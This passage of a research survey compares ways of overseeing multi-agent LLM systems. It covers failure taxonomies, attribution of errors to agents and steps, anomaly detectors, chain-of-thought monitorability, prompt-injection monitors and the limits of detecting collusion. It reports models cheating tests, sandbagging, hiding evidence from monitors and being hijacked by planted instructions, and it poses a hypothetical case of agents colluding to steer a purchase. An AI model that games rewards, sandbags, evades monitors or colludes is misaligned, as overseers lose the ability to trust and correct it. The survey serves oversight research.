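κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

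A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators still reached 0.79 on two systems that had not been used to write the list. These scores are high, but they rest on few traces, and the annotators had helped settle the definitions they were applying, so newcomers might agree less.

OpenAI's o1 language model then labelled all 1,642 traces at an average cost of $1.80 each. On traces held back for testing, it agreed with the experts on 94% of labels. That figure overstates how well it did, because most of the 14 kinds of failure are absent from most traces. The published precision and recall imply that the experts marked a failure in about 16% of cases, so a model that never reported any failure would have agreed with them about 84% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.77. The model missed 23% of the failures that the experts had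 marked, and 17% of the failures it reported were ones they had not marked. Kappa was only 0.58 when the model was given the definitions without a few labelled examples.

The seven systems contributed very unequal numbers of traces.

| System | What its agents do | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | Solve maths problems and answer exam questions in conversation | 597 |
| MetaGPT | Play the roles in a software company, following set procedures | 430 |
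| ChatDev | Play the roles in a software company, talking in pairs | 330 |
| Magentic-One | Handle general tasks on the web and in files | 195 |
| HyperAgent | Navigate, edit and run code under a planner | 30 |
| AppWorld | Operate one app each, such as email or music, under a supervisor | 30 |
| OpenManus | Work together on general tasks, here programming | 30 |

AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev supplied 83% of the traces, so MAST's statistics mostly describe agents solving math problems, answering quiz questions and writing small programs. The agents ran on models ranging from the small CodeLlama to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the mix of failures may well be different with current models.

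### What a reader needs for each label

MAST divides its 14 failure modes into three groups. Of the failures found, 44% were system design issues, 32% were misalignment between agents, and 24% were poor checking of the result. One run can contain several failures, so these percentages are not shares of runs. For an overseer, it is more useful to group the modes by what a reader must know or assume before applying each label.

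| Failure mode | MAST group | Share | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | Design | 15.7% | The trace |
| Loss of conversation history | Design | 2.8% | The trace, if it keeps what each model was shown |
| Conversation reset | Misalignment | 2.2% | The trace |
| Disobeying the task specification | Design | 11.8% | The task's requirements |
| Disobeying the role specification | Design | 1.5% | The agent's role |
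| Task derailment | Misalignment | 7.4% | The task's objective |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | Misalignment | 13.2% | The agent's written reasoning |
| Premature termination | Checking | 6.2% | What the task still required |
| No or incomplete verification | Checking | 8.2% | What the agents should have checked |
| Incorrect verification | Checking | 9.1% | The facts that the agents were checking |
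| Unaware of termination conditions | Design | 12.4% | A claim about what the agent understood |
| Failure to ask for clarification | Misalignment | 6.8% | A claim about what the agent did not know |
| Information withholding | Misalignment | 0.85% | A claim about what the agent knew |
| Ignoring another agent's input | Misalignment | 1.9% | A claim about what the agent disregarded |

A program could find repeated steps, resets and lost history by comparing records. It would make some mistakes, because MAST counts only unnecessary repetition, and some repetition has a good reason, as when the buyer in the purchasing pipeline placed its order again after a timeout. These three modes make up about 21% of the failures and are close to what people mean when they call a taxonomy mechanical.

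Another 57% involve comparing the trace with something else, such as the task, the role or the facts. For example, ChatDev's agents wrote a chess program that compiled and passed their review, but they had not tested it against the rules of chess. To label that as incomplete verification, a reader has to know that a chess program should follow the rules, but does not have to infer an aim. A reader can also identify a mismatch between reasoning and action by comparing what the agent wrote with what it did, without deciding whether the writing reveals why it acted.

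The remaining 22% of failures have labels that describe an agent's state of mind. Some of these labels could easily be replaced with descriptions of behavior. MAST defines "unaware of termination conditions" as a lack of recognition or understanding, but "kept going after the task was complete" would pick out much the same runs. Withholding is harder to restate this way. Defining it as leaving out information the agent has would be too broad, because nearly every message does that. MAST therefore specifies information that the agent possesses and that could affect another agent's decisions, so a reader has to judge what the agent knew and what the other agent needed. Cemri and colleagues point out that the same gap in a message can also arise because the other agent ignored what it received, or because the information had dropped out of the context.

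So most of the taxonomy is not mechanical, but annotators apply it consistently, even when they have to judge what an agent seems to have understood. The overall kappa is only weak evidence that they agree about withholding, though, because withholding makes up less than 1% of the failures.

Even the labels that describe a state of mind refer only to ignorance, confusion or neglect, not to an aim that conflicts with the task. In the paper's example of withholding, an agent that operates a phone app doesn't tell its supervisor what format a username must have. The supervisor doesn't ask, and the logins keep failing. The example gives no reason to suspect that the phone agent wants them to fail. MAST classifies how agents fall short of the assigned task, on the assumption that they are pursuing it.

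That assumption suits the runs from which the experts built the list, but it excludes the question about the purchasing pipeline. If Birch's chairs met the specification, the researcher disobeyed the task by recommending Cedar, and the reviewer approved the order without verifying it. The two agents would get those labels whether they were careless or working together to get the order to Cedar.

Successful runs can also receive failure labels, so a label alone does not show that a run failed. On MetaGPT, the judge found agents disobeying the task specification in 33% of successful runs and 17% of failed ones. Information withholding and unawareness of termination conditions appeared only in failed runs of MetaGPT and ChatDev, but there were few runs.

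The labels are more useful for deciding what to repair. Cemri and colleagues noticed that ChatDev's agents sometimes ended discussions they had no authority to end. Clearer role descriptions raised the number of programming tasks completed successfully from 8 of 32 (25%) to 11 (34.4%). A separate change, which let the agents keep revising until one of them confirmed that the work had passed review, raised it to 13 (40.6%). With so few tasks, the size of the gains is uncertain, but they suggest that many of these failures came from how people had organised the agents.

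### Finding the agent and the step

A MAST label applies to a whole run and does not mark where the trouble began. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define that point by imagining a correction. Replace one mistaken action with a correct one, leave everything before it as it was, and let the later steps adjust. If the run would now succeed, the mistake was a decisive error. Write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. Agent i's mistake at step t in run τ is decisive if

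Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with i's action at t corrected) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose again that Birch's chairs meet the specification. The office would have saved $2,500 if the researcher had recommended Birch at 09:02:03, or if the reviewer had opened the quotes at 09:02:34 and sent the order back. Both errors are decisive, and the definition selects the researcher's because it came first. This rule makes sense for repairing a pipeline, since correcting the first error makes the later correction unnecessary. It would mislead someone investigating collusion, because it always identifies only one culprit, however many agents took part.

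Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. An algorithm had generated all but one of the systems to suit particular tasks, and the exception was Magentic-One. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the decisive errors. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model must identify the agent and step, explain the failure, and describe what the agent should have done. An LLM judge then compares the model's answers with those of human annotators.

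The 2025 study tested three ways of getting GPT-4o to find the decisive error: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first error, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for naming the step, but averaged only 14.2%. When the model was not told the correct answer to the task, all three methods did worse than a random choice of step on the generated systems, whose logs had at most ten steps. On the longest Magentic-One logs, of 93 to 130 steps, their accuracy fell almost to zero.

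These unreliable verdicts were more useful when aggregated. Across the Magentic-One logs, each method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. An overseer could use that to decide which agent to improve, even without trusting the verdict on any particular run.

Accuracy has improved since then. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran the earlier methods with 2026 models and compared them with a new method, which traces how an error spreads from step to step. The table gives their results with GLM-5.2, one of those models. It also includes failures from a second dataset, Who&When Pro, whose makers planted the errors.

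| Method | Right agent, natural failures | Exact step, natural failures | Within three steps, natural failures | Exact step, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% |

DeFA found the exact step in 48.9% and 50.0% of natural failures with the two other models that Deng and colleagues tried. Finding the faulty step remains harder than finding the responsible agent, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same for every method it compared. DeFA's precision adds little for an overseer who will read the neighbouring steps anyway, because the method of reading the whole log at once gets within three steps of the faulty one nearly as often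 as DeFA does. A program that automatically corrects the faulty step would need its exact location.

Accuracy differs more between natural and planted errors than between most of the methods. GLM-5.2, reading the whole log at once, found the exact step in 18% of natural failures and 70% of planted ones. Most of the data nevertheless comes from planted errors. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes Who&When as the only academic dataset in which people have marked the decisive step, and reports planting errors of the kinds listed in MAST to obtain more data. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, researchers planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed.

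This procedure gives more certain labels than human judgement can, because the researchers know which step they changed. It may also make the error easier to find. A planted error is often the only mistake in a run that would otherwise have succeeded, while a natural failure may contain several mistakes, and the experts were unsure which mattered most. Some of a method's answers that are marked wrong on natural failures may therefore be reasonable.

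### Following an error through the messages

Several recent methods turn the trace into a graph, because a chronological list of events does not show which agent relied on which message. Each message, action or result is a node, linked to the earlier ones it uses. DeFA builds such a graph, looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces them back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one of its examples, a web agent retrieves a table of film rankings, and an assistant leaves out *Demon Slayer* when comparing it with another ranking, so the final answer is five films instead of six. The links from the wrong total lead back to both the table and the comparison. Since the table includes the film, the assistant made the error.

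*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks each handoff more closely. It uses Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each. Jev first estimates which earlier event each event depends on, repeats, contradicts or repairs, and BLADE keeps links with a probability of at least 0.3. BLADE then selects up to two likely sources for each event and asks Jev whether the agent used the source faithfully, misread it, accepted it without checking, passed on an existing error or repaired one. Finally, Jev rereads the whole run with these findings and picks the decisive step, which can be one where the check found nothing wrong.

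In the purchasing pipeline, the researcher's recommendation would link back to the three quotes, and the check would test whether Cedar's price was consistent with "cheapest that meets the specification". The reviewer's approval would link back to the buyer's message, which the reviewer accepted without verification. BLADE could identify both weak points, but its questions to Jev don't cover whether they had a common purpose.

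The links alone give mixed results, while adding the check on how agents use their sources helps more consistently. On Magentic-One runs with planted errors, Jev found the decisive step in 78.7% of cases without a graph, 78.4% with the links alone, and 80.9% when it also had the findings about each handoff. On Magentic-One's natural failures, the figures were 24.1%, 27.6% and 31.0%. Guo and colleagues estimate that running their method on all 1,228 failed runs in their study cost about $1.90, roughly what the MAST judge cost for a single trace.

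Their results also show that planted errors can make a method look better than it is. When BLADE reported that an agent had introduced an error by misusing a source, that step was the decisive one in 59.5% of cases with planted errors on Magentic-One but in 11.9% of natural cases. In natural failures, agents evidently misuse sources at many steps without affecting the result. Guo and colleagues also found that planting the errors had accidentally made many of them identifiable. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, the planted error was the only event that differed from its entry in the system's own progress record. They removed the record before testing. With access to it, a method might have located most of the planted errors just by finding the mismatch.

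### Detectors that learn what is normal

DeFA and BLADE start from a run already known to have failed, but LumiMAS, Solomon and colleagues' monitoring system, has to flag unusual runs itself. It logs the start and finish of each agent's work, every language model call, every tool use, and any errors. From this log it computes 35 figures for each agent's turn, including running time, token counts, the longest pause, the number of failed tool calls, the length of the output, and how often the agent repeated an action.

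The run then goes to three neural networks called autoencoders, each of which compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the input from that list. The shorter list cannot hold everything, so reconstruction relies on regularities in the training runs, which an unfamiliar run may lack. The first network processes the 35 figures, the second processes the agents' text, converted into numbers, and the third combines the compressed lists from the other two. Solomon and colleagues generated more than 2,000 fault-free training runs for each application.

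In an invented example of how the alarm works, a reviewer normally spends about a minute on an order, makes three tool calls and uses 1,200 tokens. In the purchasing log, it took four seconds, made no tool calls and used 150 tokens. In units of the usual variation between runs, these figures are 4, 3 and 3.5 below normal. A network trained only on runs with careful reviewers might rebuild all three as 1 below normal. The errors would be 3, 2 and 2.5, with a mean square of about 6.4. If ordinary runs score around 0.2 and the threshold is 1, the run triggers an alert. But a network trained on thousands of runs with equally careless reviewers would rebuild this one accurately, so it would not trigger an alert.

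The threshold matters a great deal. Solomon and colleagues set it using 200 further runs for each application, half of which contained faults of the kind they were going to test. An overseer who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect would have to choose the threshold with less information.

They tested the system on another 200 runs per application, again half of them faulty. To produce hallucinations and biased answers, they built applications around difficult question sets. The remaining faults were attacks from outside that put harmful or false material into the user's request, a web page or a database that the agents consulted. The table compares the combined detector with GPT-4o as an LLM judge, on agents running GPT-4o mini.

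| Fault | Detected by LumiMAS | False positives | Detected by LLM judge | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 63% | 10% | 25% | 6% |
| Bias | 69% | 37% | 93% | 12% |
| Attack through the user's request | 80% | 27% | 91% | 70% |
| Attack through a web page | 97% | 3% | 93% | 81% |
| False material in a database | 64% | 64% | 89% | 28% |

LumiMAS did best on the web-page attack, which sent agents to one misleading address after another. Such a fault shows up in running times and tool calls, so it can be detected without reading the text. The false material in the database mainly changed what the agents wrote. For this fault, the combined detector flagged harmless runs as often as faulty ones, which is no better than chance. The network that used only the text did somewhat better, detecting 76% of faulty runs with 38% false positives. Bias was also hard for LumiMAS to detect.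 The researchers suggest that biased answers come from the model's own training, so a biased run looks much like any other.

Across all the attacks and faults, LumiMAS had an average detection rate of 76% and an average false positive rate of 28%. If 1 run in 100 were faulty, only about 1 alert in 37 would be real. To reduce false alerts, a language model reads each flagged log and may reclassify it as harmless. This removes about 60% of the false positives. At the same fault rate, only about 1 alert in 15 would be real, even if the model never dismissed a real fault.

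Speed is a stronger argument for LumiMAS. It reaches a decision in 0.07 seconds on average and uses no tokens, while the LLM judge took 7 to 20 seconds and used several thousand tokens per run. A version of the judge that could search the web used more than a million. Training LumiMAS takes about an hour on an ordinary processor, though people may have to repeat it when they change the application. A company with many similar runs could use a detector like this to choose which ones to examine with a more expensive method.

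When the language model in LumiMAS classified faults, it tended to label attacks as hallucinations, probably because in both cases an agent's output no longer matched its input. An overseer relying on the label would then mistake deliberate interference for an agent's own error.

A message graph could show which agent relied on whose message, which none of LumiMAS's 35 figures records. LumiMAS might detect that the reviewer in the purchasing pipeline was unusually quick, but it cannot directly show that the approval had no connection to the quotes. BLADE checks for such connections, but Guo and colleagues tested it only on failed runs, so its false positive rate on successful ones is unknown.

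### Mistakes and concealment

Good results on these datasets are weak evidence that a detector would catch agents that hide what they are doing. The runs in MAST and Who&When failed because agents misread tables, repeated themselves or stopped too early, and such agents have no reason to keep their mistakes out of the log. In Who&When Pro and the LumiMAS tests, researchers planted many of the faults, often in otherwise normal runs. Neither kind of data includes agents that want to mislead their overseer and so have a reason to make their logs look ordinary.

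Failure attribution also requires someone to recognise that a run failed. The purchasing run looked successful because the order went through and the office got its 40 chairs. Unless somebody compares the quotes, nobody will put that run into a dataset of failures or ask which agent was responsible. A detector trained on normal runs may also miss the problem if the pipeline has favoured Cedar since its first day, because it will have learned to treat orders to Cedar as normal.

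Collecting more logs alone would not fill the gap, because somebody has to label them. An expert can check the table and mark the step where an assistant left out a film, but can't label a recommendation as collusion when the log would look the same if only Cedar's chairs had the fire-safety certificate. To get reliable labels for collusion, researchers have to run experiments in which they decide what the agents stand to gain.

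## Experiments comparing monitors that see actions with monitors that see reasoning

To compare monitors, researchers can set up runs in which they know whether the agent misbehaved, show each monitor a different part of the same trace, and count how often it catches the misbehavior. Most of these experiments test a single agent. They measure how much it helps a monitor to see the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, but not whether it helps as much when agents coordinate.

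Baker and colleagues at OpenAI made the comparison well known in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They studied models trained by reinforcement learning to write code, with a reward when the code passed tests. Some models learned to collect the reward without solving the task, for example by ending the program before the tests could fail. Yang, Hu and colleagues recount in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) that GPT-4o monitored the record of each run for such cheating. The monitor was far more effective when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs. Baker and colleagues also found that training a model against the monitor can make its reasoning less informative while the cheating continues.

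It makes sense that seeing the model's reasoning helps monitors catch this kind of cheating. A line of code that ends a program early may be a cheat or a legitimate way to handle an error, and it may not be possible to tell which from the code alone. If the model has just written that the task is too hard and it will get around the tests, there is little doubt that it is cheating.

### How researchers score monitorability

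Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, turned the comparison into a set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests of its flagship model, uses the same tests with a few additions. The system card defines chain-of-thought monitorability as whether a monitor can infer particular properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. In each test, one model does a task, a second model answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare the answer with what they know to be true.

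| Kind of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the task, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Choose a problem that has only a few possible solutions | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | Choose a task where they can check some property of the result | Whether the result has that property, such as code that cheats |

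Only some of these tests involve misbehaviour. A model that mentions using a hint counts as monitorable even if there was nothing wrong with using it. The score therefore reflects how openly a model works more than how often a monitor catches misbehaviour.

The score goes by the name g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), another study that uses it, gives the formula:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false positive rate).

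A monitor that catches 90% of positive cases and wrongly flags 20% of negative ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Flagging at random scores at most 0.25, when each case has a 50% chance of being flagged.

The formula gives both kinds of error equal weight, so it can hide large practical differences between monitors. Suppose one monitor catches 80% of bad runs and clears 80% of harmless ones, while another catches 64% of bad runs and clears every harmless one. Both score 0.64. If 1 run in 1,000 is bad, only about 1 in 250 of the first monitor's alerts is real, while all of the second monitor's alerts are real.

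*Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the observed model, independent of the monitor's capability. But computing a monitorability score requires choosing a monitor. When Yang and colleagues gave the same transcripts to 22 models, the share of misbehaviour each missed ranged from below 10% to about 70%. A score is therefore best read as describing the observed model and the monitor together, and comparisons are fair only if the monitor stays the same.

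Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning (legibility) and whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output (coverage). The rater does not have to detect anything. The frontier models they tested did well on both measures. They recommend using these ratings alongside tests in which a model tries to evade its monitor.

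### When reasoning helps and when actions are enough

OpenAI compares three monitors, all of which see the task. The first also reads the chain of thought, the second reads the tool calls and outputs, and the third reads everything. Guan and colleagues had found that monitors with access to the reasoning, alone or with everything else, did substantially better than monitors limited to actions. They had also found that a model was generally easier to monitor when it reasoned for longer.

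*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in much smaller models, which pass the text through the same layers several times. With more passes, one model's final answers sometimes became shorter and no longer explained how a cue in the question had led to the answer, although its reasoning still did. The paper presents these as selected examples and doesn't treat them as evidence of concealment.

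In tests like these, the only "action" is a short written answer, so the action-only monitor has very little to read. An agent that makes dozens of tool calls gives it much more. When OpenAI instructed models to sabotage a reconstruction of OpenAI's services while doing an ordinary programming task, monitors that saw the actions did significantly better than the one that saw only the reasoning. A monitor that saw the whole trace and was set to miss as little as possible caught nearly all of the successful sabotage.

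OpenAI concludes that a monitor can catch many highly destructive acts without seeing the model's reasoning. Deliberate acts that look just like honest mistakes are harder to catch. OpenAI's example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model gave it on purpose, so the monitor needs other evidence, such as the model's reasoning.

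The purchasing pipeline contains both sorts. The tool calls show when an order above $10,000 lacks a signature, and the researcher's thoughts about it would add little. But if the researcher recommends Cedar and notes in its chain of thought that only Cedar's chairs have the fire-safety certificate, the overseer has an innocent explanation that the actions alone did not supply.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor for both models, Astra scored lower than its predecessor for most lengths of reasoning when the monitor read only the reasoning, generally lower when the monitor read everything, and higher when the monitor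 read only actions.

Most of the decline in the reasoning scores occurs because Astra writes less. Its chains of thought are often short and sometimes empty, and they leave out information the monitor needs. In several tests the gap largely disappears when OpenAI compares longer chains of the same length, but in others it doesn't. In a test that adds a patient's opinion to health questions, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers in that test still acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

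Only part of the rise in the action-only scores reflects a real improvement. In two tests, Astra's answers were more open about what had influenced them. In another test, where both models were leaking confidential figures, Astra scored better only because it hid the leak less skilfully. In a fourth, the difference came mostly from two cases in which the monitor misread what GPT-5.6 Sol had done. Someone has to read the runs to find out which of these explanations accounts for a higher score.

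When told to evade monitoring, Astra kept evidence out of its reasoning much more successfully than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and in one test just knowing about the monitor had some of the same effect. The *Safety overview* stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests that push the model to evade, and that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Both points are fair, but the ordinary scores dropped without anyone asking the model to hide anything.

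Astra can also do more without writing its reasoning down. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a competition maths problem that takes a human 30.9 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI has so far found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so tasks that need written reasoning should still leave evidence. But as models need written reasoning for fewer tasks, a monitor that reads it will have less to read.

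Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of a looped design in Astra. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and is still investigating the cause.

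### Checking each action against the user's goal

AlignmentCheck, the monitor that Abbasi and colleagues ran on hijacked agents, checks only whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set, whereas the monitors in OpenAI's tests answer many different questions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as part of a set of safeguards that Meta built for its own agents. In this design, a language model checks the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. Meta withholds tool outputs from the monitor because instructions planted in them might mislead it as well as the agent.

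If a user asks for a summary of renewable energy news, the agent may search for recent articles but shouldn't open the user's private notes. The model's prompt includes an instruction to give the agent the benefit of the doubt. Actions related to the request count as aligned even if they don't directly advance it, and so do unrelated actions with no apparent effect, such as waiting.

Meta tested AlignmentCheck on 600 scenarios, half of which contained planted instructions. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, it detected over 83% of hijacked runs and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless ones. At an attack rate of 2%, about 4 in 10 alerts would be real. Abbasi and colleagues calculated fewer than 1 in 10 for the same attack rate, but with a different judge and other data. Results also depended strongly on the judge in Meta's own comparison of models, where the smallest ones raised far more false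 alarms.

A second test compared AlignmentCheck with PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that looks for wording typical of attempts to override an agent's instructions. The test used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 tasks. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of successful harmless runs that each safeguard would have stopped by mistake.

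| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Successful harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% | – |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% | 9.7% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% | 10.6% |

AlignmentCheck prevented more attacks but stopped about one in ten of the harmless runs that would have succeeded. That rate is higher than the 2.5% on Meta's own scenarios, perhaps partly because a false alarm at any step was enough to stop a run, so the risk grew with each step.

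AlignmentCheck's advantage over PromptGuard 2 in the table could come from ascribing goals rather than matching patterns, but it could also come from differences in input or model size. PromptGuard 2 reads what the user and the tools send to the agent, while AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning and actions. AlignmentCheck also uses a far larger model as its judge.

A correct verdict doesn't show that the judge identified the goal, either. In one of Meta's examples, text planted in a search result led a shopping agent to list the user's saved apartments. All six judges flagged the action, but the smallest wrongly described the agent as searching for product numbers. The agent had written that the user had changed the request. On Dennett's account, we could say that it still wanted to do what the user asked but had acquired a false belief about what that was. AlignmentCheck flags the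 action whether the agent has a false belief or a different goal. That is enough to guard against hijacking, but an investigator looking for deception would need to know more.

AlignmentCheck would probably have approved the whole purchasing run. Its judge is instructed to clear actions that relate to the request, and getting quotes, recommending a supplier and placing an order all relate to the request for 40 chairs. The judge is also instructed to evaluate only the latest action, with the earlier ones as context. Even if the three agents were steering the order to Cedar, each step would still look like part of buying chairs.

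### Richer evidence or a better question

Reading an agent's reasoning improves detection in some experiments, but these results don't establish that monitors do better when they infer the agent's goals. A monitor that can read the chain of thought has more evidence, whether or not it uses that evidence to infer goals. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to reasoning helped where the agent had explicitly revealed a hidden side task that its tool calls did not show. A monitor hardly needs to infer a goal that the agent has written down, and a keyword search might have found some of these cases.

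Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that holds the evidence fixed and changes only the question. The same monitor would read the same runs twice. Once it would check whether any step broke a rule from a list written in advance, and once it would say what the agent was trying to achieve and whether the user would object. The researchers would give both versions equally long prompts and as many examples, and set both to the same false positive rate. They would then repeat the whole comparison without the chain of thought. With invented detection rates, the results might look like this:

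| Evidence | Question about rules | Question about aims |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 50% |
| Actions and reasoning | 75% | 80% |

Here, seeing the reasoning adds 30 to 35 percentage points, and asking about aims adds 5 to 10. A study that compared only the top left and bottom right cells would find a 40-point gain and might attribute all of it to goal ascription.

The choice of runs matters as much as the prompts. In the purchasing pipeline, experimenters could create two sets of runs with the same false recommendation, one in which the researcher agent misreads Cedar's price and one in which it stands to gain if Cedar gets the order. If asking about aims is useful, it should separate the two sets better than the rules do. An ordinary program should also apply the rules, because a language model asked to apply them may infer aims anyway.

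No published study seems to have run this experiment in full, but several have varied the question in other ways. *OwlSight* (2026) gives a monitor the same reasoning twice and has it look first for the Pauli exclusion principle, a rule in physics, and then for the binomial theorem. The monitor correctly finds only the first. This confirms that the verdict depends on the question, but both questions are about which steps the reasoning contains. *Hodoscope* (2026) compares two prompts that differ only in their instructions, but its baseline already mixes the two approaches. The baseline asks about aims, telling the monitor to look for actions "intended to pass the tests" rather than to solve the task, but it also sets a rule to report any modification of the tests regardless of the agent's reasons.

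Yang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of prompts, pairing 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with harmless responses to the same tasks and trying two prompts on each. One required only a verdict, and the other also required the monitor to quote its evidence. Asking for quotations reduced the number of missed safety violations but sharply increased false alarms on the harmless responses. It made little difference for answers swayed by a hint or social pressure, perhaps because the influence is spread through the text and no single passage shows it. The wording of a prompt can therefore change both kinds of error on the same transcript, although neither prompt was specifically about aims.

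Their training experiment tested the other kind of monitor, one that learns patterns. Before training, a small model missed 59% of the safety violations in a set of code tests. After training on violations of the same kind, it missed none. But it then missed 86% of cases where a model exploited loopholes in the instructions for programming tasks. Even when trained on the full set of examples, it missed 70% of unfamiliar loophole cases, compared with 49% before any training. What the model had learned about one kind of misbehaviour evidently did not transfer to another. Asking about aims might transfer better, since the question isn't specific to any one trick, but this hasn't been tested.

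OpenAI's tests of sandbagging come closest to showing that what a monitor looks for can matter more than how much it reads. OpenAI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to answer some multiple-choice questions wrongly on purpose and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the reasoning, but looked specifically for sandbagging, caught nearly all of the deliberate errors. The first stage of the company's general monitoring system read the whole run and caught almost none. A wrong answer is sandbagging only if the model intended it, so a monitor looking for sandbagging has to consider why the model answered as it did. The two monitors may also have differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison. When Astra was given the same instructions, the specialised monitor caught fewer than 11% of the errors, because Astra's reasoning usually didn't reveal that they were deliberate.

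Monitors can also score well for reasons unrelated to either evidence or aims. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) built a classifier that used only the length of each run. On R-Judge, a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.940, nearly as good as a classifier that used the content. When they matched the lengths of safe and unsafe runs, its performance fell to chance. An experiment that varies the question a monitor is asked would also need to match run lengths. Otherwise, a prompt could appear to make the monitor better at recognising aims when it had only made it more likely to flag long runs.

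### Several agents whose separate actions are harmless

The experiments above concern what a monitor can learn from one agent. Hu and Wang tested pipelines in which each agent's contribution looked harmless and the harm appeared only when the pipeline combined the contributions. An outside attacker had supplied the pieces, so the agents were not colluding, but colluding agents would pose a similar problem for an overseer who reads agents one at a time.

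Hu and Wang prove a limit on what such an overseer can achieve. Let d be the total variation distance between harmless and bad runs as they appear to the monitor, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that anything it might look for occurs in one and in the other. Then

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ d.

Suppose the distance between the reviewer's messages in colluding runs and those in honest runs is only 0.02. A monitor that reads one message and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones can catch at most 3% of colluding ones. The proof covers every way of reading the message, so the limit holds whether the monitor applies a rule or infers the reviewer's goal. To catch more without flagging more honest messages, the overseer needs information beyond that one message.

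In Hu and Wang's experiments, a trained detector reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 when the pieces still contained suspicious traces and about 0.50 when they did not. Joining the pieces into one text left the lower score at 0.50. A monitor that scored whether the pieces could fit together into a single object separated the bad runs from the rest perfectly. In another test, a monitor that saw all the pieces but not how to interpret them stopped none of 50 attacks, while a monitor that also had this information stopped all 50. Hu and Wang present the latter monitor as an upper bound, since a real overseer would seldom have the information.

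*Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (2026) found that monitors reading all the agents' traces together flagged 41% of attacks divided among several agents, compared with 82% when a single agent carried out the whole attack. Reading the traces together is therefore necessary for detecting some kinds of misbehaviour, but not sufficient. No published experiment yet seems to compare an action-only monitor with one that reads reasoning when agents coordinate on their own initiative through individually harmless steps.

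The pieces in Hu and Wang's main tests formed a computer program, which gave the monitor something definite to recognise. The same method did worse than chance on a harmful instruction in ordinary language. They suggest that for other kinds of harm, the monitor may need to reconstruct a plan, a belief or a set of permissions. In the purchasing pipeline, this would be a plan to get the order to Cedar, and to look for it the overseer would have to ask what the agents' separate steps were meant to achieve together.

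## Experiments on collusion: judging messages against measuring outcomes

Colluding agents may leave a plan in their messages, a gain in their results, or both. An overseer can find the gain just by comparing the results with a standard, but finding the plan requires asking what the agents were trying to do. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the same runs, in which teams of language-model agents had to cooperate on a task.

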